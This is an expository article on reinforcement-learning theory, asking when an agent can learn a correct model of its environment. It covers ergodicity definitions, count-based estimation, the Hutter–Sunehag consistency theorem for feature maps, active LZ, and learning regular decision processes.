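# Can an agent learn a correct model of its environment from its own perceptions and actions?

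## What a correct model is, and what ergodicity means

An agent that does not know the rules of its environment can try to infer them by acting, perceiving what follows, and looking for regularities. It thereby builds a model, which is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and a possible next action, and returns probabilities for the next perception. Control engineers call building such a model "system identification". In reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which agents learn from rewards, a model lets the agent plan by comparing courses of action without trying each one.

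Given unlimited data, whether the agent's model becomes correct depends on how much of the past matters to what comes next, what the agent assumed at the start, and whether the situations it needs to learn about keep coming back. This last condition is usually called ergodicity. Authors use both "correct" and "ergodic" in several senses, so two theorems can seem to disagree when only their definitions differ.

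### The loop of action and perception

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes an agent and its environment as interacting in cycles. In each cycle the agent acts, and then the environment produces a perception, which may include a reward. The *history* is the sequence of actions and perceptions so far, and it is all the evidence the agent has. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or its probability, for every history. An *environment* is a rule that gives the probability of the next perception for every history and action. In a deterministic environment, all these probabilities are 0 or 1.

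When the policy and the environment are both computable, Hutter pictures them as two programs joined by two tapes. One tape carries the agent's actions to the environment, and the other carries perceptions back. Each program also has a private work tape that the other cannot read, so the agent sees the environment's output but not the mechanism that produces it.

The agent cannot find out what follows a given history by waiting for it to recur, because a history gets longer with every cycle and so never occurs twice. With two actions and two perceptions, there are already more than a million possible histories after ten cycles. To learn, the agent needs a *state*, which is a summary of the history that recurs and still contains everything relevant to the future.

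In a *Markov decision process* (MDP), the next state depends only on the current state and action. If the agent does not see the state, the process is a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Fox, 2016) describes a world with a state and an agent that receives observations whose probabilities depend on that state. The agent keeps a memory that it updates with each observation. For example, an agent may see whether a lamp is on but not how worn its filament is, and that wear governs how long the lamp will last.

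### Five standards of correctness

The most demanding standard requires the model to be the same program as the environment, with the same inner workings. No amount of evidence can establish that. Suppose a lamp comes on in each cycle with probability one half. One program could toss a single coin and switch the lamp on for heads, while another could toss two coins and switch it on when they match. Every history has the same probability under both programs. *Consistency of Feature Markov Processes* (Hutter and Sunehag, 2010) makes the same point about hidden Markov models, in which a chain of unseen states emits visible symbols with fixed probabilities. Different parameters can define the same distribution over outcomes, and the paper's measure of fit reaches its best value at the true parameters and at all equivalent ones.

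The other standards concern only predictions. A model that is the same program as the environment meets all of them, but none of them is enough for the agent to recover that program.

A model is *correct everywhere* if it gives the true probabilities of what follows any sequence of actions, including those the agent has never tried. It is *correct on the path taken* if it gives the true probabilities of what follows when the agent acts on its own policy, even if it is wrong about other actions. For example, an agent that never touches a certain switch can have the right probabilities for everything it will ever see but be wrong about what the switch does.

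Matching the *long-run frequencies under one way of acting* is easier still. Suppose a lamp comes on only in cycles 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. It comes on ten times in the first thousand cycles, and the fraction of cycles in which it is on tends to zero. The model "always off" therefore gets every long-run frequency right, even though it is wrong infinitely often. Hutter and Sunehag find the same limitation in criteria that average over an endless future, because information that helps for only a finite number of steps doesn't change such an average.

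Finally, a model can be *best in class*, meaning it predicts as well as any model the learner can represent, though none of them may be true. For example, if a lamp strictly alternates between on and off, but the learner treats every cycle as a toss of a coin with a fixed bias, its best model gives on and off equal probability. That model predicts no better than chance, although the lamp is perfectly predictable, and more data will not help. How useful this standard is therefore depends on which models the learner can represent. For a Bayesian learner, the corresponding concern is whether its prior has a grain of truth, meaning that it gives the true environment a probability above zero.

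### Learning by counting

In a finite, fully observed MDP the agent can aim at correctness everywhere with nothing more than a table of counts. Gu, Mitra and Javidi (2026), in *κ-Explorer*, write out the standard estimator. Let N(s, a) be the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s, and N(s, a, s') the number of those times on which state s' came next. The estimate is

P̂(s' | s, a) = N(s, a, s') / N(s, a).

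For a pair that the agent has never tried, the formula divides zero by zero and the estimate is arbitrary. Gu and colleagues use a uniform distribution for such pairs.

The counts come from one long run in which each state depends on the one before it, but they behave like independent samples because of the Markov property. Each time the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is a fresh draw from the same distribution, whatever happened earlier. Lee, Ryu and Aggarwal (2026) use this fact for a fixed policy in *Learning Policy from a Single Trajectory in Average-Reward Markov Decision Process*. They note that the states that follow successive visits to one state are independent and identically distributed, even though the trajectory as a whole is not. By the law of large numbers, the estimate for a state-action pair converges to the true distribution if the agent tries that pair infinitely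 often, but it stops changing if the agent stops trying the pair.

When an agent estimates the probability p of an outcome from n trials, its typical error is √(p(1−p)/n). For p = 0.8 that is 0.04 after 100 trials and 0.004 after 10,000, so each further decimal place requires a hundred times as much data. If an outcome is certain, the estimate is exact after one trial, although the agent cannot know this from one trial. Gu and colleagues bound the total error over all possible next states by the sum of √(p(1−p)) over those states, divided by √n, which is 0.08 for an 80/20 split after 100 trials.

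The errors of different pairs can be combined into one measure of the model's accuracy in several ways. *Active Model Estimation in Markov Decision Processes* (Tarbouriech, Shekhar and colleagues, 2020), which treats an accurate model as a goal in its own right, compares the average error with the worst error over all pairs. Limiting the worst error gives a stronger guarantee. If no pair has an error above ε, a plan computed from the model is close to optimal for any reward function, with a loss of order ε/(1−γ)², where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each further step into the future. The multiplier 1/(1−γ)² is 100 at γ = 0.9 and 10,000 at γ = 0.99, so an agent that plans further ahead needs a much more accurate model. The drawback of the worst-case criterion is that the agent may spend most of its time on one very noisy, uninteresting pair.

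### Two rooms and a door

In a simple example, an agent lives in a house with two rooms and a lamp in each. In every cycle, the lamp in the first room is on with probability 0.8 and the lamp in the second room with probability 0.3, independently of the past. The agent sees which room it is in and whether the lamp there is on, and it can stay or use the door to the other room. To keep the numbers simple, we assume the agent knows that a lamp's current state doesn't affect the next cycle, so it needs only one count per room.

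If the door opens both ways, the agent can learn everything as long as it keeps returning to each room, because both estimates then converge. It doesn't have to divide its time equally. To estimate both lamps with equal accuracy, it needs 21 looks at the second for every 16 at the first, because p(1−p) is 0.21 for the second lamp and 0.16 for the first. In a larger house, the agent could not simply choose such proportions because, as Gu and colleagues stress, it has to travel through other states to reach a neglected one.

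Now suppose the door locks behind the agent. The agent watches the first lamp for 100 cycles, sees it on 76 times, and walks through the door. Its estimate for the first lamp stays at 0.76 forever, while its estimate for the second lamp keeps improving. From then on, its model can become correct on the path taken and match all the long-run frequencies, but it will not become correct everywhere.

An agent can learn the first lamp to any accuracy it fixes in advance by staying in the first room long enough. After 10,000 cycles, its error is about 0.004. But to learn the first lamp exactly in the limit, it must stay forever, and then it never sees the second lamp, so no policy learns both exactly. The second room would be a trap if entering it also ruled out the best long-run reward.

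Real machines can also take steps they cannot undo. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) give the example of a robot helicopter learning to fly, which cannot recover on its own after a crash. They argue that most physical systems would break before any reasonable exploration had taken place, and that researchers who present ergodicity as a harmless technical assumption are assuming that this does not happen.

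### One run or many

In its broadest sense, "ergodic" means that one long run of a process gives the same statistics as many parallel runs. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to rewards. A reward process is ergodic if the average over one endless run equals the average over many runs at a single moment.

Their example of a failure is a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps, but each trip carries a 1% chance that someone in the crowd destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. Averaged over many robots making one trip each, the direct route earns about 89 points and the safe route earns 80. But a single robot that always takes the direct route has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 trips, and in the long run it earns nothing.

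The example matters for learning a model as well as for earning rewards. A company with a thousand robots can estimate the 1% risk by counting wrecks. A single robot counting its own trips will estimate the risk as zero until it is wrecked, and then it can no longer use the estimate. Similarly, a thousand agents starting in the first room of the house could pool what they saw before the door locked, but a single agent has only one chance to observe that room.

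Whether an environment's rewards are ergodic does not, however, determine whether an agent can learn its rules. Baumann and colleagues also discuss a betting game in which each toss of a fair coin raises the player's wealth by 50% or cuts it by 40%. Expected wealth grows by 5% a round, yet a win and a loss together turn 100 into 90, and almost every player who keeps betting everything ends up with next to nothing. The rewards are not ergodic, but a player can still learn the coin's odds by counting heads.

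### The senses of "ergodic"

Most definitions concern Markov chains, which have no actions and whose next state depends only on the current one. Fixing a policy that depends only on the current state turns an MDP into a chain, and different policies generally give different chains. A *communicating class* is a set of states that can all be reached from one another, and it is *essential* if the process cannot leave it. The table applies the main definitions to the two versions of the house.

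| Definition | What it describes | Door opens both ways | Door locks behind the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The frequency of every finite substring converges | a sequence of perceptions | depends on how the agent acts | yes, to limits that depend on where the agent ends up |
| Every state can reach every other | a chain under a given policy | yes, if the policy uses the door from both rooms | no |
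| There is a unique essential communicating class | a chain under a given policy | yes, unless the policy stays put in both rooms | yes, if the policy uses the door |
| Every policy leads to a single recurrent class | an MDP | no | no |
| Some policy visits every state infinitely often | an MDP | yes | no |
| Communicating | an MDP | yes | no |
| Weakly communicating | an MDP | yes | no |

Hutter and Sunehag use the definition by substrings for sequences and call a chain ergodic when every state can reach every other. Baumann and colleagues also require that the chain not be periodic. A lamp that strictly alternates between on and off is therefore ergodic under Hutter and Sunehag's definition for chains but not under Baumann and colleagues'. The lamp is on half the time, so its frequencies converge along a single run. But copies started in the same state are all on or all off at any moment,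 so the average across them never converges. Periodicity is not a problem for an agent that counts along a single run.

If a finite chain has only one essential class, its long-run frequencies do not depend on where it starts. Lecture notes from Ulm University show that the essential classes of a finite chain are exactly the recurrent ones, those to which the process keeps returning. According to notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a chain with only one such class has a unique stationary distribution, which gives each state's long-run share of the time, and it visits every state in that class infinitely often. States outside the class have a share of zero, and the agent sees them only finitely often. Ergodicity in this sense is therefore too weak to guarantee a model that is correct everywhere. The locked house is ergodic in this sense under any policy that uses the door, but the estimate for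 the first lamp still stops changing.

Requiring good behaviour under every policy does not solve the problem. Baumann and colleagues call an MDP ergodic if every deterministic policy that depends only on the current state gives a single recurrent class. The house with the two-way door fails this test because an agent that always stays put never leaves its starting room, yet an agent that moves between the rooms can learn the whole house. Other MDPs pass the test even though no agent can fully learn them. One example is the house with the locking door, changed so that the agent cannot stay in the first room. Every policy then leads to the second room, so there is a single recurrent class, but every agent sees the first lamp only once.

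A learner needs to be able to go back. Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, calls an MDP ergodic if some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability 1, and says this is the least demanding definition in use. Gu and colleagues assume that the MDP is *communicating*, meaning that for every pair of states, some policy gets from one to the other with positive probability in finite time. Moldovan and Abbeel use "ergodic" for nearly the same property, which they paraphrase as "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". Recoverable environments extend this idea beyond MDPs.

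For finite MDPs, Hutter's condition and the communicating condition are equivalent. If one policy visits every state infinitely often, then every state must be reachable from every other. Conversely, in a communicating MDP, an agent that picks its actions uniformly at random visits every state infinitely often. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that these random actions give a chain in which every state can reach every other, since adding actions to a policy never removes a path. Hutter bounds the time this takes. With S states, A actions and a smallest non-zero transition probability of q, random actions reach any given state within S−1 steps with probability at least (q/A)^(S−1). The number of visits therefore grows in proportion to time, and the error of the estimates made from the counts shrinks like one over the square root of time.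 The constant can be very small, however. With ten states, two actions and deterministic transitions, the bound is 1/512.

A *weakly communicating* MDP, as Lee and colleagues define it, may also contain states that are transient under every policy, which means the agent eventually leaves them for good whatever it does. An example is an entrance hall that the agent must leave and cannot re-enter. The locked house is not weakly communicating, because an agent can stay in its first room forever.

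### Agent and environment together

Convergence depends on what the agent actually does, whereas the definitions for MDPs all concern what some policy could do or what every policy must do. An agent in a communicating MDP can therefore still stop exploring too soon. *Navigating to the Best Policy in Markov Decision Processes* (2021) studies agents that take a random action with a probability that decreases over time as t^(−α). In a chain of S states where progress toward the far end depends on those random actions, any α above 1/(S−1) leaves a positive probability that the agent visits the last state only finitely often. With five states, the probability of a random action must decrease no faster than t^(−1/4) to rule this out. According to Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a Bayesian agent with a bounded planning horizon can fail to explore even an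 ergodic finite MDP if its prior is unfavourable enough.

Some papers therefore place their assumption on a policy rather than on the whole environment. *Auto-exploration for online reinforcement learning* (2025) requires only that one optimal policy produce a Markov chain in which every state can reach every other. Earlier work might require this of every policy the learner produces. Under the weaker assumption, any policy that gives each action a positive probability also reaches every state. Fox notes that the world's dynamics and the agent's policy jointly induce the process, and that some policies are not ergodic.

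The agent can even make its perceptions non-ergodic and still learn a correct model. In the house with the two-way door, it could spend one cycle in the first room, two in the second, four in the first, eight in the second, and so on. The share of time it has spent in the first room then keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds. The overall frequency of seeing a lamp on therefore swings between roughly 0.47 and 0.63 and never converges, so the sequence is not ergodic. But the agent returns to each room infinitely often, so both estimates converge to the true values.

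That works because the agent sees the state and can keep a separate count for each room. A learner that must first discover the states has to compare whole models by how well they fit the sequence, and the convergence of frequencies matters much more for that comparison. Hutter and Sunehag therefore call an environment *ergodically generated* if, whenever the agent's action frequencies in each state converge, the frequencies of transitions and perceptions also converge to those of a chain in which every state can reach every other.

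## Choosing a finite-memory model: the consistency theorem of Hutter and Sunehag

An agent that does not see the state must decide which features of its history to treat as the state before it can count anything. In 2010 Hutter and Sunehag proved that a simple scoring rule eventually makes this choice correctly if some fixed number of recent perceptions always determines the state. Their main proof is for a learner that only observes, and they extend it to one that acts, under a condition that an agent may violate by learning.

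### Scoring a choice of states

The scoring idea predates the proof. In *Feature Markov Decision Processes*, Hutter (2008) considered maps that send each history to one of a finite number of states, and asked how well an MDP describes the resulting sequence of states, actions and rewards. If a map keeps the whole history, no state recurs, so the agent has no repeated transitions to count. Counting is easy when every history maps to the same state, but this discards everything that could help prediction.

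Hutter scores a map by the length, in bits, of a code for the states and rewards, given the actions. The best map has the shortest code. Each frequency the agent has to estimate adds about ½ log₂ n bits after n cycles, because the estimate has an error of about 1/√n, and encoding it more precisely than that would waste bits.

His small example has an agent with only one action. In each cycle it sees a fair coin flip, 0 or 1, and receives a reward equal to twice the previous flip plus the current one. The candidate maps keep the last k flips. Putting n = 1,000 into Hutter's formulas gives these code lengths:

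| Flips kept | States | Bits for the states | Bits for the rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2,015 | 2,015 |
| 1 | 2 | 1,009 | 1,027 | 2,036 |
| 2 | 4 | 1,048 | 48 | 1,096 |
| 3 | 8 | 1,195 | 84 | 1,279 |

If the agent keeps two flips, the reward is certain, and the code only has to record one new flip per cycle. Keeping a third flip does not improve the predictions but doubles the number of states whose frequencies the agent must estimate. Keeping one flip is slightly worse than keeping none, although Hutter expects some approximate map to usually have the shortest code in realistic problems.

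Hutter and Sunehag work with a more general score. Let y₁, …, yₙ be the perceptions so far, Φ a map with S states, and θ̂ₙ the frequencies of transitions and perceptions that the learner has counted in the states Φ produces. Then

Costₙ(Φ) = −log Pr(y₁, …, yₙ | θ̂ₙ) + pen(n, S).

The first term is small when the fitted model gives the data a high probability. The penalty grows with the number of states and with time, but more slowly than the amount of data, so pen(n, S)/n tends to zero. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty of ½ log n for each free parameter.

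### Machines with bounded memory

The theorem concerns maps that a *finite-state machine* can compute. Such a machine has finitely many states and a fixed rule that gives the next state from the current state and the new perception. The machine has *bounded memory* if, for some number κ, the last κ + 1 perceptions always determine the current state.

*Feature Reinforcement Learning* (2009) gives an example in which the states are the strings 0, 01, 011 and 111, and the current state is the one that the history ends with. If 1 means that a lamp is on, the state records how long the lamp has been on, up to three cycles. The last three perceptions determine the state, so κ is 2.

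Some sets of endings don't make a machine, because the old state and the next perception don't always determine the new state. For example, any long enough history ends with exactly one of the strings 1, 00, 010 and 110. But if the state is 1 and the next perception is 0, the new state is 010 or 110, depending on what came before the 1, which the old state doesn't include.

A machine becomes a source of data once each state has a probability for each next perception. Hutter and Sunehag say that a learner's data are *sampled ergodically* from the machine if, with these probabilities, the machine's states form a Markov chain in which every state can reach every other. An example is a lamp that always comes on after being off, and is equally likely to be on or off after being on. Crutchfield and Jurgens (2025), in *Agentic Information Theory*, call this the golden mean process. The last perception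 determines the state, and the lamp is on two thirds of the time.

### Why the right map wins

Theorem 26 assumes a finite list of maps, each computed by a bounded-memory machine, and data sampled ergodically from a bounded-memory machine. Under these assumptions, with probability 1 there is a time N after which the lowest-cost map always has the best limiting parameters that any map on the list can achieve. If some map on the list can represent the true source, those parameters give the true probabilities. The proof has four steps.

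1. **The frequency of every finite string of perceptions converges.** Since every state of the source can reach every other, each state s has a long-run share of the time, Pr(s). From s, the source produces a given string w with a fixed probability Pr(w | s). The frequency of w therefore tends to the sum of Pr(s) Pr(w | s) over all states. For the lamp that is never off twice, the string "on, on" has a frequency of one third.

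2. **The state frequencies of every map converge, including those of the wrong maps.** If a map's states are endings of the history, the map goes from one state to another exactly when a particular string appears in the data. The transition frequency is then the frequency of that string divided by the frequency of the first state's string, and both converge. Any other machine of bounded memory lumps such endings together, so its frequencies are built from sums of frequencies that converge.

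3. **The cost per perception of every map converges.** For any fixed parameters θ, −(1/n) log Pr(y₁, …, yₙ | θ) tends to a number H(θ₀, θ), where θ₀ stands for the true parameters. This is the *cross-entropy*, the average number of bits per perception that a code designed for θ needs when the data come from θ₀. The learner re-estimates its parameters in every cycle, so the proof needs the convergence to be uniform over θ, and for ergodic sources it is.

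4. **Worse maps fall behind in proportion to time.** H(θ₀, θ) is lowest at the true parameters and their equivalents. A map whose limiting cross-entropy is higher by c bits falls behind by about cn bits after n cycles. The penalty grows more slowly than n, so it cannot make up the difference for ever. As the list is finite, a single N serves for all the maps on it.

For the lamp that is never off twice in a row, a map with only one state treats each cycle as an independent toss with probability 2/3 of "on", so encoding the perceptions takes 0.918 bits per cycle. With a map that keeps the last perception, encoding takes one bit after "on" and none after "off", or 0.667 bits on average. This saves about 250 bits over 1,000 cycles, while the BIC penalty for the extra parameter is only about 5 bits. A map that keeps the last two perceptions predicts no better and adds about 5 more bits to the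 penalty.

The theorem doesn't give the size of N. If two maps differ by only a thousandth of a bit per cycle, the worse one may rank above the better one for thousands of cycles, and the learner cannot tell whether N has passed.

### An infinite list of maps

The learner in Theorem 26 starts with a finite list, so someone has to guess in advance how much memory could matter. Hutter and Sunehag also consider countably infinite lists, such as all machines of bounded memory. With an infinite list, the learner can overfit, because however long the history is, some map on the list has enough states to fit it almost perfectly.

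Hutter and Sunehag prove consistency for infinite lists of maps under two conditions. First, for every k, the list may contain only finitely many maps with at most k states, a condition that machines of bounded memory meet. Second, the penalty must be strong enough that, from some time on, no model with more states than the best one has a lower cost. Only finitely many maps then remain as candidates, so the earlier proof applies. The learner also ends up with no more states than it needs, which Theorem 26 doesn't guarantee.

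How strong the penalty must be is still an open question. Earlier work on hidden Markov models showed that a penalty of log n times a cubic polynomial in the number of states is enough. Hutter and Sunehag conjecture that the much weaker BIC penalty also satisfies the condition with probability 1, as it does in the related problem of finding how many past symbols a Markov chain depends on.

### The even process

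A source can have few states and still not have bounded memory. Suppose a lamp always stays on for an even number of cycles, possibly zero, between one "off" and the next. After an even number of cycles on, it is equally likely to be on or off in the next cycle. After an odd number, it always stays on. This is the *even process*, which has just two states, "even" and "odd".

An observer who has seen the lamp go off once can keep track of the state from then on, but one who remembers only the last ten cycles cannot tell the state if the lamp was on in all of them. The same is true of any finite window, so no κ is large enough. Crutchfield and Jurgens point out that the even process and the golden mean process have the same entropy rate, two thirds of a bit per cycle, and need the same amount of stored information for optimal prediction. But only the golden mean process has a finite window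 that reveals its state.

The prediction loss shrinks quickly as the window grows. For an even window length k, all k cycles show the lamp on with probability 2^(−k/2), which is 1/32 for k = 10 and about one in a thousand for k = 20. When this happens, the best prediction from the window gives "on" a probability of 2/3, while the true value is 1/2 or 1. The average loss is about 0.25 × 2^(−k/2) bits per cycle, or 0.008 bits for a window of ten. It never reaches zero, so a learner that can choose any window will keep moving to longer ones as it gathers data and never settle on a final map.

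The obstacle is the list of maps, not the score. Hutter and Sunehag use bounded memory to get from the frequencies of strings to the frequencies of states. When the data come from a finite machine, this step doesn't need bounded memory, because the true state and the candidate machine's state together form a finite Markov chain, and the frequencies along any run of such a chain converge. A learner could therefore still select a map with the states "off", "on for an odd number of cycles" and "on for an even number" if its list included one.

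Crutchfield and Jurgens prove that if an agent looks at a stationary, ergodic process through a window of fixed finite width and computes some quantity from what it sees, the resulting series is also stationary and ergodic. A process is stationary if its probabilities don't change over time. For a stationary source, this result directly gives the second step of the proof of Theorem 26, because the state of a bounded-memory machine is a quantity computed from such a window.

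They also apply the result to the states of an optimal predictor, arguing that these too depend on a finite window. The even process is a counterexample to this reasoning, but their conclusion still holds because any fixed function of the whole past preserves ergodicity. However, their agent only observes. When an agent's actions influence what it sees, the process need not be stationary.

### When the learner also acts

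To include actions, Hutter and Sunehag let the machine read events, each consisting of an action, an observation and a reward. The current state and the chosen action fix the probabilities of the next observation and reward. By Theorem 34, the learner eventually selects a map with the best limiting parameters if all the machines involved have bounded memory, the environment is ergodically generated, and the frequency of each action in each state of the true machine converges. The proof is short because, once the action frequencies converge, the acting learner is in the same position as one that only watches.

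The result is limited because the version of the cost in Theorem 34 measures only how well the model predicts rewards, with actions and observations as side information. In the limit, the agent therefore has a correct model of the rewards it receives under its settled habits. This model meets the standard of matching long-run frequencies under one way of acting, but it isn't guaranteed to predict what would happen if the agent changed its habits.

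The assumption that the environment is ergodically generated is also strong. Read strictly, it excludes even the two-room house with a door that opens both ways, because the agent may end up staying in one room. In the 2008 paper, Hutter described reality as a "non-ergodic partially observable uncertain unknown environment".

A learning agent's action frequencies may also fail to converge. The agent chooses its actions using a model, selects the model by its fit to the data, and produces the data by acting. Suppose that two maps have similar scores, and that in a certain state the plan based on map A pulls the left lever, which produces data favouring B, while the plan based on map B pulls the right lever, which produces data favouring A. After n cycles the leading map can be ahead by an amount proportional to n, and the other map then needs a further number of cycles proportional to n to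 overtake it. The agent therefore switches back and forth in ever longer phases, and the share of left pulls never converges. The costs per cycle of the two maps need not converge either, so the limits that the proof compares may not exist.

An agent can avoid this by fixing its behaviour in advance. If it always acts at random, the frequencies converge and the theorem applies, but it never uses what it learns. Hutter and Sunehag leave the choice of actions to future work.

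### An agent that chooses its own actions

Farias, Moallemi and colleagues (2007) had already given a partial answer in *Universal Reinforcement Learning*. They designed an agent that learns a model and acts on it at the same time, without assuming that its action frequencies converge. They do assume that the last K actions and observations contain everything relevant to the next observation, for some K that the agent doesn't know. The agent tries to minimise its long-run average cost.

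The method, *active LZ*, borrows from the Lempel–Ziv algorithm for compressing files. The agent divides its history into phrases, and each phrase ends as soon as it differs from the beginning of every earlier phrase. The *context* is everything since the current phrase began. For each context and action, the agent counts which observations followed, and adds one half to every count so that no estimate is zero. If there are three possible observations and one of them followed three times out of four, its estimated probability is 3.5/5.5, or about 0.64. The agent also estimates the future cost from each context. In a context it has seen before, it usually takes the action with the lowest estimated cost, but it sometimes picks an action at random, with a probability that declines over time. In a new context it always picks at random.

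Phrases get longer as the agent gathers experience, so for any K, the context is longer than K in all but a vanishing share of steps. In each context, the logarithmic loss of the add-one-half rule exceeds that of the best fixed distribution, chosen in hindsight, by an amount that grows only logarithmically with time. This holds for every sequence of observations, even one that an adversary picks, so it does not depend on the agent's policy. The number of contexts after T steps grows no faster than T/log T, so the average excess loss tends to zero. Hence the share of steps in which the estimate for the next observation is off by more than any fixed amount also tends to zero. Random exploration then ensures that the estimates for later observations, which the agent needs for planning, are also accurate in nearly all steps.

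Under these conditions, Farias and colleagues prove that the agent's average cost converges to the optimum with probability 1. They also assume that the best achievable average cost doesn't depend on the starting point. This assumption can fail if an early action can lock the agent into one part of the environment, and the result then applies only to the part where the agent ends up. The two-way house, which Hutter and Sunehag's condition excludes, satisfies the assumption.

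They tested the agent at rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that plays rock again after beating scissors with rock, and otherwise plays at random. The best strategy is to play scissors until it loses to rock, play paper once for a certain win, and repeat. The opponent takes three games on average to play rock, and the player's expected score over those games is zero, so the player gains an average of one point every four games. With a win counted as −1, the optimal average cost is −0.25 per game.

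A rival program used Lempel–Ziv prediction to guess the opponent's next move and played the best reply to it. It improved a little, then stalled well short of the optimum. It looked only one game ahead, and every move is equally good in a single game against a random opponent, so it had no reason to prefer scissors. Even a player who knew the opponent's rule and took every certain win, but otherwise moved at random, would average only −0.10. Active LZ kept improving but took a long time to approach −0.25.

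The theory also predicts slow progress. The bound on the share of inaccurate predictions shrinks like log log T/log T, which, ignoring constants, is still about 0.12 after a trillion steps. Exploration must also decline slowly, no faster than a small power of 1/log t. If that power is 1/5 and the constant in front is 1, the agent still picks actions at random in more than half of its familiar contexts after a million steps, and in about a third of them after 10¹⁰⁰. In the 2010 journal version, Farias and colleagues call the rate slow but typical of Lempel–Ziv methods, and suggest that a better weighting of contexts might speed it up. They leave open what happens when the future depends on an unlimited stretch of the past, as in the even process, and in POMDPs generally.

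Selecting a single map can work better in practice. The agent in *Feature Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (Nguyen, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) used a random search to find a good context map, then learned to act in the resulting MDP. It outperformed active LZ. It was also competitive with a program that averages over all context maps up to a chosen depth, and used less time and memory than that program.

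### Choosing a map by its rewards

Active LZ reaches the best average cost without settling on a finite model. Later work further separates good behaviour from correct modelling. In *Selecting the State-Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, Maillard, Munos and Ryabko (2013) give the agent a finite list of maps. They assume that at least one map turns the environment into a weakly communicating MDP, and assume nothing about the others. Their approach applies, for example, when the environment depends on the last k perceptions and the agent knows only an upper limit on k.

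Their algorithm works in stages, each twice as long as the last. At the start of each stage the agent tries every map in turn as if it were correct and records the average reward. For the rest of the stage it uses the map with the highest guaranteed reward, which is the recorded average minus a margin for error, and drops that map if the rewards fall below the guarantee. The agent's *regret* is the difference between the reward that the best policy for a correct map would have received and the reward the agent received. Over T steps, regret grows in proportion to T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, so the average regret per step tends to zero.

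Maillard and colleagues stress that the algorithm never identifies the correct map. An ordinary statistical test couldn't identify it, because such a test requires some assumption about what the data look like when a map is wrong. Identifying it is also unnecessary, since a wrong map doesn't reduce the agent's reward as long as it keeps earning as much as the right one would. The only requirement is that the algorithm doesn't eliminate the right map.

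In 2019 Ortner, Pirotta and colleagues reduced the regret to the order of √T for communicating MDPs (*Regret Bounds for Learning State Representations in Reinforcement Learning*). Over a million steps, ignoring constants, that lowers the average loss per step from about 0.01 to 0.001. An earlier algorithm's proof of the same rate relied on another result that turned out to contain a mistake. The new algorithm, too, can keep using a wrong map indefinitely if the rewards are good enough. *Selecting Near-Optimal Approximate State Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) drops the requirement that at least one map on the list be exactly right.

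Theorem 34 therefore gives a correct model of the rewards but no rule for acting, while the regret bounds come with a rule for acting but don't guarantee that the agent's model is correct.

### Finite machines with unbounded memory

In another line of work, the agent learns the machine itself instead of using a fixed window. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) defines a *regular decision process* as having a finite set of hidden states, a rule that gives the next state from the current state, action and observation, and a probability for each observation given the state and action. The history determines the hidden state exactly. The even process is a regular decision process with a single action, which has no effect.

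Ronca and De Giacomo (2021), in *Efficient PAC Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes*, prove that an agent can, with high probability, learn a near-optimal policy for a regular decision process in time polynomial in a set of parameters that describe the process. The agent first learns a finite machine from its data, then treats the machine's states as the states of an MDP, which it solves. To act, it runs the machine on its history to keep track of the state.

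To learn the machine, the agent has to decide whether two histories lead to the same state, which it can do by comparing what follows each. *Tractable Offline Learning of Regular Decision Processes* (2024) gives a test for this. Suppose the agent compares the probabilities of m sets of futures, and that whenever two states differ, at least one of these probabilities differs by μ or more. Then the test detects the difference with probability at least 1 − δ if it has 8 ln(4m/δ)/μ² samples from each state. In the even process, the chance that the lamp goes off next is 1/2 in one state and 0 in the other, so μ is at least 1/2. With m = 100 and δ = 0.05, about 290 samples from each state are enough. If μ were 0.05, the agent would need about 29,000.

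The test assumes that the agent can collect many samples of what follows the same history. This is easy when the data come in separate episodes that all begin in the same state, because short histories then recur. An agent with one endless history needs another way to return to a known state. In the even process, every "off" provides one, because the lamp is then always in the state "even". But if a lamp's behaviour depends on whether it has been on an odd or even number of times since the beginning, no perception resets the count.

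## When the agent's memory is too short

The methods described so far can find the right states if some candidate on the learner's list has them. Often none does, because the relevant fact lies further back than the agent can remember. The agent's estimates may still converge, but each is an average over situations that the agent cannot tell apart. That average depends on how often each situation occurs, which depends on what the agent does. Two agents in the same environment can therefore learn different models, each of which fits its agent's data as well as possible.

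### Trees of recent perceptions

*A Reinforcement Learning Algorithm in Partially Observable Environments Using Short-Term Memory* (Suematsu and Hayashi, 1998) describes a learner that keeps its memory in a *history tree*. To find its current state, the agent starts at the root and follows the branch for its latest perception, then the branch for the action before that, then the perception before that, until it reaches a leaf. Branches can differ in length, so the agent looks further back only where this helps. In one example, the environment has three hidden states. One produces perception 1, and the other two both produce perception 2. The agent therefore needs to look further back only after perception 2, to tell those two states apart.

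The agent treats the leaves as the states of an MDP. For each leaf and action, it counts how often each perception followed and averages the rewards. It then solves the MDP to get a policy.

The agent chooses the tree with the highest posterior probability. Suppose a button has worked in 10 of 20 pushes, and the agent began by treating all success rates as equally plausible. With a single leaf, encoding the outcomes takes 21.9 bits. If looking one step further back sorts the pushes into a leaf with 9 successes in 10 and a leaf with 1 in 10, the encoding takes only 13.6 bits. If each leaf has 5 successes in 10, it takes 22.9 bits, so the split adds one bit without improving the predictions. The prior can also favour small trees.

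The posterior ranks the trees by score, a tree's prior probability times the probability it gives to the perceptions so far. The trees are all prunings of one large tree, and apart from the prior, the logarithm of a tree's score is a sum over its leaves. A new perception changes only the terms for nodes along one path from the root, so the work per cycle does not grow with the history.

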